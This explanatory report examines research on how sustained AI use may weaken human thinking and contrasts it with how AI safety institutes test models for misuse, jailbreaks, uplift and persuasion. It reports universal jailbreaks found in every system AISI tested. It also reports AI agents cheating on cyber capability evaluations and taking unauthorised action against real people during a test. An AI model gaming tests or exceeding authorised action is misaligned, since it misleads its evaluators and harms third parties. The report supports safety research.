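# Evaluating the effects of sustained AI use on human thinking: what safety institutes test and what they leave out

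## Key terms and how reliance on AI could weaken thinking

Psychologists, computer scientists and medical educators study the cognitive effects of sustained AI use. They ask whether people who work with chatbots and similar tools for months or years think, learn and decide differently when they have to manage without them. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that test advanced AI models and research their risks. Much of that testing concerns misuse, such as whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

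Misuse and weakened thinking are very different concerns. Suppose a chatbot refuses every dangerous request but solves every algebra problem that a sixteen-year-old types into it. By summer, the student hands in perfect homework but can solve fewer equations alone than classmates who worked through theirs by hand. The chatbot would still pass a misuse test, because testers score its replies to dangerous requests and don't test the student's algebra.

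### Terms

Cognitive offloading is a neutral term for handing a mental task to a tool or another person. *Offloading items from memory*, a study of short-term memory, gives everyday examples such as writing a grocery list, putting an appointment in an online calendar and working out a tip on a calculator. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review by four psychologists, places AI in a long history of such tools that includes satellite navigation and the internet.

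Overreliance means accepting or depending on AI output more than its reliability warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include two AISI researchers, treats it as a behaviour, regardless of how people feel about the tool. A programmer overrelies when she accepts AI-written code with a security hole that she knew enough to catch. Lawyers overrelied on a chatbot when they filed a court brief citing six cases it had invented. The paper distinguishes overreliance from dependence, a longer pattern in which AI replaces a person's own judgement and learning. The distinction matters more as models improve, because people using a model that is nearly always right have few chances to overrely on it but can still become dependent.

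Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, as when an office worker who wrote her own reports for ten years lets a chatbot draft them and then struggles to structure one herself. Non-acquisition, which medical writers call "never-skilling", is the failure to learn a skill in the first place because AI did the practice tasks, as when a new colleague has had the chatbot since his first day and never learns to structure a report. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (Greengrass, 2026) adds "mis-skilling", where a doctor absorbs wrong or biased AI output and goes on reasoning from it.

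Both office workers may turn in excellent reports. Their assisted performance, how well they do the task with AI available, is high. Their unassisted performance, how well they do it without, is low, and it shows only when somebody takes the AI away. A withdrawal test does this on purpose, measuring unassisted performance after a period of AI use. (Whether the unassisted score matters to people who will always have AI at hand is a separate dispute.)

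Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, from the basic abilities those skills draw on, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect the skills to be more vulnerable. Their reason is that, in research on brain training, people tend to get better at the exercises and little else. If deliberate training barely changes a basic ability, disuse may not change it much either. This inference is plausible but not certain, because an ability that is hard to improve could still be easy to lose. Cash and colleagues note that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

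### Why deskilling and non-acquisition need different tests

To find deskilling, a researcher needs an earlier score from the same person. A radiologist who finds 80% of tumours without AI today may once have found 90%, or may always have found 80%. If her score has fallen, comparing her with similar radiologists who never used AI would help to rule out other causes, such as harder cases or a change of equipment.

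Comparing a person's score with their own earlier score can miss non-acquisition. Suppose a student working without help solves 20% of algebra problems in September and 45% in June, after a year of AI-assisted homework. He has improved by 25 points. But if similar classmates who learned without AI went from 20% to 65%, he has missed out on 20 points of learning, which his own scores don't show. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, make the same point about medical trainees. A skill that never formed does not show up as a decline, especially in assessments that assume the trainee once had it.

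The cleanest comparison randomly assigns learners to work with or without AI. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, expect the learners with AI to improve quickly and pull ahead, then fall below those who never had it once the AI is withheld. Researchers who measured performance only while the AI was available would wrongly conclude that it had helped people learn.

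### Proposed routes from use to lasting harm

Four ways that reliance on AI could weaken thinking come up repeatedly in the literature: people may lose practice, learn to expect instant answers, check fluent output less carefully, and misjudge their own ability. There is much more evidence for some of these than for others.

Lost practice is the best-supported explanation of how reliance on AI could weaken thinking. A child adding two and two counts on fingers at first and, after enough repetitions, remembers the answer. Many kinds of skill develop this way, and they fade with disuse. As Macnamara and colleagues point out, AI lets people stop exercising a skill while still doing the task. A surgeon who uses AI guidance still operates every week but may no longer choose the technique or find the anatomical landmarks herself.

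Aviation is the closest precedent. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of pilots who had trained to fly manually and then spent most of their careers flying highly automated aircraft. Their manual control and instrument scanning had declined but were largely intact. The pilots had become much worse at keeping track of where the aircraft was, remembering what came next and recognising instrument failures. Cognitive skills seem to decay faster than physical ones, and AI assistants take over mainly cognitive work, so Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to do more damage than autopilot did.

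For beginners, the loss comes earlier in the process. *Protecting Human Cognition in the Age of AI* (Singh, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a novice programmer who is stuck on a problem. Without a chatbot, she reads several web pages, works out what they mean, tries the ideas on her own code, compares approaches and judges which source to believe. With a chatbot, she can get working code at once and skip most of those steps, losing the practice they would have given her.

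In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. Two years later, Cash and colleagues think it almost certain that handing over practice to AI harms the learning of a skill, and they cite a classroom experiment in mathematics. Tsim and colleagues list no empirical support for never-skilling. These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the classroom experiment concerned one new mathematical concept, whereas Tsim and colleagues mean a clinical competence that fails to form over years of training. As evidence that people lose existing skills, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites one contested observational study of doctors, the aviation precedent and a set of small or correlational findings, and weighs them against a large body of research on earlier technologies that suggests the opposite.

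The idea that AI could weaken thinking by changing people's expectations is more speculative. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) observe that a good mentor sometimes holds back the answer so that the student learns to work through difficulty. Chatbots rarely do this. Somebody who gets a complete solution within seconds, many times a day, may come to expect one, and may then give up on problems they could have solved with a few more minutes' work. Liu and colleagues measured persistence, which is how long a person keeps trying before giving up, by counting the problems people skipped after losing access to AI. They suggest that changed expectations explain the skipping, but offer this as a conjecture ("we posit"). People might also skip problems because a problem feels harder just after help has disappeared. That feeling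 might be gone by the next morning, whereas a learned expectation should last longer.

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) suggest why chatbots behave so unlike mentors. Developers tune models partly on people's ratings of individual replies. A rater can tell immediately whether a reply saved effort, but not whether a hundred such replies will leave the user more or less capable. This gives developers a reason to build systems that answer at once, though it is not evidence that users' expectations shift.

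The style of a chatbot's output can lead users to check it less. Chatbots state true and invented things in the same confident prose, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake this polish for reliability. Singh and colleagues draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who held that reflective thinking starts in doubt. They argue that when a person brings a doubt to a chatbot, the answer is so well organised that it raises no further doubt, and the person doesn't check it.

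It is less clear that the effect would last. Macnamara and colleagues observe that bias towards a machine's advice disappears when the machine is taken away, because there is no longer any advice to defer to. Weak checking could still cause a lasting change if the user remembers the unchecked errors as facts, which is mis-skilling, or if checking is itself a skill that fades when people stop doing it. Greengrass worries about the second possibility in clinicians, who may let AI judge whether a diagnosis is sound as well as reach it. People's overreliance on fluent answers in the moment is fairly well documented, but the claim that this habit damages their judgement afterwards remains a hypothesis.

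Misjudging one's own ability could make all of this worse. A surgeon whose AI-assisted operations keep going well has good reason to believe her skills are sharp. She seldom finds out how she would do without the AI, so she sees no need to practise. Learners make a similar mistake when a clear explanation leaves them feeling that they understand more than they do. Tsim and colleagues cite studies in which people who relied more on AI got worse at spotting its errors but stayed just as confident. These studies support the claim that people misjudge their ability, but it is still conjecture that misplaced confidence leads them to neglect practice and so lose skill over the years.

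Asking people about a decline in their thinking will not reveal it if they cannot perceive it, which is a problem for the existing research. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 584 empirical papers on digital technology and thinking. Only 21 concerned AI, and those relied overwhelmingly on self-reports. The searches ended in August 2025, so the count misses more than a year of newer work. The review describes the erosion of higher-order thinking by AI as hypothesised.

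### Routes in the other direction

AI can also act as a tutor. In the mathematics experiment that Cash and colleagues discuss, some students used a version of the AI that probed what they knew and withheld the answers. These students did no worse than the others once they no longer had the AI. This is a modest result, since a good tutor should leave students better off. Cash and colleagues also mention preliminary evidence of gains when people use AI for feedback on their own attempts or study its output as an example to imitate. Denton and colleagues note that tutoring software improved learning well before chatbots existed.

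Offloading can also free effort for harder work. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, a paper on why people offload, describes an experiment by Storm and Stone in which saving one list of words on a computer made it easier to learn the next, because the old words interfered less. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* proposes that AI pull data from medical records so that doctors can spend the saved attention on complicated judgements and on talking to patients. This is a proposal, not a finding, and it assumes that doctors will spend the attention that way and that the routine work taught them nothing. Greengrass doubts the second assumption, since filtering information and deciding what deserves attention are themselves skills that clinicians need. Experts probably stand to gain more than beginners from this kind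 of offloading, because they have already learned the lower-level work they hand over.

Whether AI helps or harms a person's thinking depends heavily on what they hand over to it. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, imagines two people who each use AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to produce the central argument. A count of their requests would treat them as identical. Ru also distinguishes carrying out a step from directing the work. Someone can let AI do all the calculations and still decide what the problem is and when an answer is good enough. Someone else can do most of the typing but follow the chatbot's lead on both decisions. A study that records only hours of use will group these people together, and harm to some could cancel out benefit to others in its results.

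The average effect on a user could therefore be small, or even positive, and still matter because so many people use these tools. In early December 2026, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had announced 900 million in February. If one in a hundred weekly users lost a skill they would have wanted to keep, that would be 12 million people, and a study of a few hundred volunteers would probably miss it. The weekly figure includes people who ask only one question, so it overstates how many use ChatGPT heavily enough for any of these routes to affect them. It also leaves out people who use only rival products.

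## How safety institutes test for misuse and dangerous capabilities

Safety institutes have public money, technical staff and access to unreleased models, a combination few university researchers can match. They have used these resources mainly to find out what a model could do if an attacker used it or if it escaped human control. AISI, which describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security, has published enough about its methods to show how such tests work from start to finish.

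### The institutes and when they test

AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023. It has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Under voluntary agreements, companies let it test leading models before release, and it also tests models after launch. AISI is not a regulator, so the companies decide whether to release a model. If AISI finds a problem, it can tell the developer and brief ministers and allied governments.

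AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. It lists six areas: cyberattacks, science that could be used for either research or weapons, crime, AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight, the resilience of society, and influence over people (which includes AISI's work on persuasion). AISI says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive, so it may have run tests that do not appear in its publications.

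The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and changed its name again in 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's mandate is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The center also assesses models from rival countries and checks them for back doors.

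CAISI also tests models before and after release, under voluntary agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators test whether a model that refuses to help with an attack would be able to.

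It has since become harder to find out what the US government tests. In August 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities but had not disclosed the metrics. The framework was still secret a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials then declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) described CAISSI as tiny, without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. The PBS News version, *AP sources*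 (2026), says CAISSI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

The secrecy could affect other institutes. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose the early access that much of its testing depends on.

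Unlike the other institutes, the EU's AI Office has legal authority, because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. Japan set up its institute inside an information-technology agency, South Korea in a state-funded electronics research institute, and Singapore at a university. Canada's and Australia's institutes began in their industry departments, and Australia's is the newest of the group. India created one under its national AI programme.

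### The international network

Nine countries and the EU coordinate their work through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The nine are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. India is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

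*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which AISI published in February 2026, describes that meeting. Members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, estimate performance realistically and consider other languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently from place to place. They did not agree on whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Some evaluators start from a risk model, while others only record how well an AI model does on a public set of tasks.

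The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Several institutes published their own advice alongside it. Singapore's covered testing a whole product, not only the model inside it. Canada's advice was to be as open as possible about methods but withhold details that could help an attacker. Members have also tested models together, and the UK, Singapore and Japan led a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks using software tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

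The joint guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers only tests in which software gives a model tasks and grades its answers. It defines uplift studies, which compare people working with and without AI, but excludes them and safeguard tests, which later publications may cover. The only method on which the network has issued detailed guidance therefore involves no human users.

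### Automated task sets

An automated task set is an exam for models, and AISI's biology test shows how evaluators build one. They begin by writing down the test's purpose and the ability they want to measure, in this case scientific knowledge that could help somebody do dangerous work. AISI then wrote more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It developed the set privately, which makes it less likely that a model has been trained on the questions and scores higher than its knowledge warrants. People with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 38% on the test, which gave AISI a human score to compare with the model's.

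Next, the evaluators settle the conditions, such as the wording of the instructions and the tools and computing power available to the model. They usually try several set-ups, because a badly prompted model looks weaker than it is. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes how two weeks of improving the software around a model raised its success rate on some cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, without any change to the model itself.

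The model then answers every question, typically ten times, and a second model grades the answers. NAAIMES advises evaluators to check a sample of those grades against human judgement. On the biology questions, models in 2022 scored about 40% below the human experts. By 2025 the best scored about 60% above them, or roughly 61% against the experts' 38%.

Grading is simpler in hacking exercises. Evaluators hide a short piece of text, known as a flag, in a practice computer system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the flag. AISI had more than 80 automated cyber tests by May 2025. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of the tasks that suit a person with under a year's experience, and two years later the best completed half. AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish was doubling about every eight months, but in May 2026 it reported that the pace had quickened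 to a doubling every few months.

A high score usually leads to more testing before any decision. Automated tests are quick enough to run before a release, but AISI finds that they often underestimate what a model can do at its best. It therefore has cyber specialists work with the model directly to see how much it can do and how little help it needs. If the concern remains, AISI reports it to officials and to the developer, who can strengthen the safeguards. France's institute recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change it, then run a simple test to see whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

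CAISSI also works with outside companies on task sets. In October 2026, the AI company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk AI models pose in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

More capable models have made these tests harder to run and to trust. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass may not mean that the model has the skill. It also found that how capable an agent appears depends partly on how much computing power it is allowed to use. In one routine cyber test, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and AISI has since tightened the security of its test environments.

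NAAIMES acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that evaluators who automate their grading tend to drift towards whatever a machine can easily score. A machine can easily score a model's answer to a chemistry question, but not what a student learns from reading it.

### Safeguard tests

Safeguard tests check which requests a model will help with. In the simplest version, evaluators send it a large batch of requests that it should refuse and count how often it helps. AISI did this with questions about crime, which it wrote with other parts of the UK government and reworded many times. A second model classified each reply as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies would suggest weak refusal training, and AISI passes such findings to developers. However, the test used only single text messages, and a real criminal would probably try again after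 a refusal.

In the harder version, specialists act like that criminal and look for a jailbreak, a way of getting the model to answer requests it should refuse. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many harmful requests. They record whether they find one, how long it takes and whether the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The developer then gets a chance to fix the weakness, but a fix to an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, does not reach the copies people already have.

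AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, but they have become much harder to find in some. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first in about 10 minutes using a technique that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and a new technique, which AISI reports as a roughly 40-fold increase in effort.

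The 40-fold figure comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not mean that AI in general has become 40 times safer. Basic, widely known techniques still break some recent models, and a model that is well protected on biology can be easy to break on other subjects. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's ability, as measured by a standard science test, and its resistance to attack. It concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into defences. Hours of expert effort may also become a less useful measure. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

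A successful jailbreak also doesn't show how much danger follows. The answer may be wrong, or a beginner may be unable to use it.

### Uplift studies

Uplift studies address that last problem by testing people. Researchers recruit volunteers and randomly assign some to use AI and the rest to use what they would have had anyway, normally internet search. Everyone attempts the same tasks, and the difference between the groups' results is the uplift. If AI helps beginners a great deal, developers and governments have reason to demand stronger safeguards, because more people could do harm than if it helped only experts.

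AISI ran a study of this kind in which people without a scientific background tried to write a protocol, or step-by-step instructions, for a laboratory procedure in virology. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), which is a large effect even at the low end. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI.

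A model that writes good laboratory instructions may not help a novice carry them out, because laboratory work takes manual skill and judgement that a novice may not get from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models of mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks, though a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. AISI reports more worrying results from its internal studies, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more did better. The link between consulting the model more and doing better is weak evidence that the model caused the success, since people who ask more questions may be more careful or more determined.

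The institute commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to run a trial on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated multi-step attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants ranged from novices to technically skilled people who were not experts. Half could use AI tools, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

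Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. However, the trial's estimates for completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant, and small groups can differ widely by chance. If 40 people with AI and 40 without it each had an even chance of success, the two groups' completion rates would still differ by 20 points or more about one time in ten.

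Similar caution applies to the trial's results on speed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures exclude participants who failed. If AI helped some slower participants finish when they would otherwise have failed, their times would raise the AI group's average and the figures would understate the benefit.

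Safeguards also got in the way. Half of the about 78 people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those, around 16 people, had to follow up three times or more. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, and somebody with a jailbreak might have gained more. The models were also getting old by the time the results came out in May 2026. That spring, AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end, the second model to do so. A novice who can hand over a whole attack to a model may need very little skill, so the trial probably understates the help available from models released since.

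Uplift studies are slow and the method is still unsettled. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who work on these studies and found problems at every stage. The remedies they describe include standard libraries of tasks, which would make trials easier to compare. In November 2026 the US agency NIST opened draft guidance for comment until 22 February 2027, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The method is also used outside misuse testing. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study, carried out with the UK government's Future of Work Unit, of how much AI raises productivity on ordinary workplace tasks.

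The misuse trials all score people while they can use the AI. This is the right choice for testing misuse, since a real attacker would keep using the AI throughout the attack. But a novice who asked the AI to explain each command gets the same score as one who pasted in commands without reading them.

A withdrawal test would distinguish between them. Neither AISI's account of the protocol study nor RAND's summary of the cyber trial mentions one, and no published report of one has been found for the laboratory trial.

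In RAND's study, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. They suggest that it gave people some mixture of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. Retesting participants a week later without AI could help distinguish the two. Those who had picked up basic skills should still do better than the control group, while those who had kept going only because help was at hand might do no better, or might give up sooner.

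## What the institutes study about users, and where that work stops

Safety institutes also study ordinary users. AISI's Human Influence team runs experiments on how conversations with AI change what these users believe, feel and do. Unlike participants in the misuse trials, who stand in for potential attackers, participants in these experiments stand in for people who might be harmed. In a spring 2026 job advertisement, AISI describes the team's purpose as identifying "risks to human agency and wellbeing" and lists topics including persuasion, deception, advice-giving, emotional relationships with AI, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

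These studies are large, and some follow people for weeks or months. No published institute study has been found that tests what users can do without AI after a period of relying on it.

### Persuasion and political knowledge

AISI's biggest experiments on users concern political opinion. Its joint project with the University of Oxford drew on nearly 77,000 UK participants and 91,000 conversations with AI, according to Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The resulting paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), appeared in *Science* that December.

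Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about British politics, chatted with a model that the researchers had told to argue for one side, and then rated the statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In one of the studies, the researchers went back to participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained.

AISI reports that larger models changed opinions more, and that training a model specifically to persuade had a larger effect than making it bigger. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. For example, telling a model to fill the conversation with facts persuaded more people, but more of its claims were wrong.

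*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with an AI model or a human persuader. Several of the researchers work at AISI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had spent about eight hours researching the issues and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited a model to messages as short and as slow as a debater's, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests that AI's advantage came mostly from how much information it could produce in the time available.

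In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them rated the political statements once more. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

This is the longest follow-up found in an institute's published work on users, and it shows that researchers can reach thousands of participants again most of a year later. But it measured the remaining effects of very brief contact with AI, since half of the conversations took less than 14 minutes. Someone who talks politics with a chatbot every evening for ten months might change far more, or might learn to discount what it tells them.

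Hackenburg and colleagues also came close to measuring judgement. They checked the accuracy of each persuader's claims and asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between the two was only 0.05, meaning that people who had heard many false claims were hardly more suspicious than people who had heard few. The researchers measured this in a single conversation and did not test whether months of such conversations would make people better or worse at spotting falsehoods.

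AISI has also studied people who use chatbots for political information. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK voters about the week before the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about election topics, which AISI says is equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

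The same researchers ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched two political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then answered questions about what they believed. According to AISI, belief in true statements rose and belief in false ones fell by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive. AISI adds that other studies have reached less reassuring conclusions about AI and misinformation.

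These trials measured what people knew after one piece of research, not whether AI affects their ability to do research. Suppose one voter reads four web pages about a tax proposal and works out which to believe, while another reads a chatbot's summary. They may do equally well on a quiz that afternoon, although only the first has practised comparing sources. Missing that practice once matters little, but the effect might be large over several years.

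### Attachment and personal advice

AISI surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, about using AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction. It found that 33% had done so in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among those who had, 68% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and 5% used a dedicated companion app. All the respondents had signed up for a month-long experiment with AI, so they may have been more interested in the technology than other people of the same age and background.

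AISI studied how users react when a companion becomes unavailable by analysing posts in an online community for users of Character.AI, a companion app. The community had about 2.5 million members and normally produced around 33 posts an hour. During one outage in June 2025, posting rose to more than 30 times the usual rate. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some said they were losing sleep or neglecting responsibilities.

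The outage took AI away from users without warning, much as a withdrawal test does on purpose, but AISI could observe only what people chose to write about their feelings. The posts also make it hard to tell how common the distress was. At thirty times the normal rate, members wrote about 1,000 posts an hour, so even if every post came from a different person, fewer than one member in 2,000 posted in any given hour.

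Stronger evidence comes from the month-long experiment itself, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) designed it to separate how much people like an AI from how much they want to keep using it. They adjusted the internal activity of an open-weight model to produce five versions. The coldest was formal and avoided any hint of a relationship, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Each of the 2,028 participants discussed either personal matters or politics with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and came back a month later.

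At first, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points. Over the same month, participants became sadder about their conversations ending, especially if they had a warmer version. At the end, the researchers offered everyone the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% accepted. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency.

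The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness and general wellbeing before and after the month. They detected no benefit or harm from the warmer versions. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations.

For one of the trial's measures, reliance, the researchers asked people whether they wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, and whether they acted on its advice or used its information. Participants who talked about personal matters scored 7 points higher than the politics group in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. So people can come to rely on a chatbot more within a month, at least when they discuss their own problems with it.

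However, someone can rely more on a chatbot and still be able to manage without it. A woman who asks it every day how to handle her brother may cope just as well on her own if it goes offline. The paper describes no test of this, such as giving participants an unfamiliar personal problem to work through alone at the start and end of the month. The amount of use was also small. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours, which a programmer who works with AI all day would exceed in a morning.

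AISI has studied personal advice more directly. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about their hobbies. People who had described their problem as very severe were the least likely to follow the advice, though 62% of them said they had.

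Taking advice from AI brought no lasting benefit or harm to wellbeing compared with chatting about hobbies. Following good advice isn't overreliance, and nearly all the advice in this trial was good. The researchers used software to replace potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. That was the right way to protect participants, but it means the trial could not show whether they would have recognised and ignored bad advice.

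Google DeepMind, a company rather than an institute, has tried something closer to that. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. After the last session, participants had to list unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that made some impossible suggestions. The researchers led participants to believe that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible answers. The task directly measures overreliance by testing whether people accept bad suggestions when they have a reason to check them. But because participants still had the AI's help, it could not show how well they would have done alone.

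### Overreliance in AISI's plans and grants

AISI's plans come closer to addressing the effects of AI on thinking than its published experiments do. In its May 2025 research agenda, AISI lists "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" among the large-scale risks it intends to model, along with instability in financial markets and disruption to jobs. AISI does not define overreliance there or say how it would measure it.

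The agenda also raises the possibility, in the Human Influence team's plans, that AI could "erode individual autonomy". The concern is that people who hand over decisions to AI become easier to steer or manipulate. A person can lose autonomy in this sense without losing any ability, as when a chatbot talks someone who is good at arithmetic into a bad investment. A student who never learns to write an essay, on the other hand, has lost something even if nobody has manipulated him.

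A few months later, AISI explained what it meant by overreliance in *Navigating the uncharted*, where its Societal Resilience team names "critical overreliance" as one of its four priorities, alongside emotional dependence, fraud and financial instability. Its examples of critical decisions are "managing energy grids, supply chain systems, or telecommunications networks". AISI therefore wants to prevent accidents or widespread failures caused by operators of essential services relying too much on AI.

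Research on critical overreliance could still include deskilling. An engineer who has let AI balance the electricity grid for five years may not remember how to do it when the AI fails, which could cause a blackout. A study could reasonably test her with the AI switched off. But it would cover a small number of specialists, not the millions of people who use chatbots for homework, emails and reports.

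AISI writes that widely accessible AI tools are "undermining learning and overwhelming educators", a stronger claim than most researchers in the field would make. It offers this claim as background and cites no study for it. After the team's four priorities, AISI lists education among further areas the team is interested in monitoring.

AISI also funds outside researchers. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced in April 2025 that 20 projects, chosen from more than 300 applications, had won grants of up to £200,000 each. Most of the projects concern the safety of AI systems or the sectors that use them. They include work on AI agents in telecoms networks, disinformation during security incidents and the oversight of language models in hospitals.

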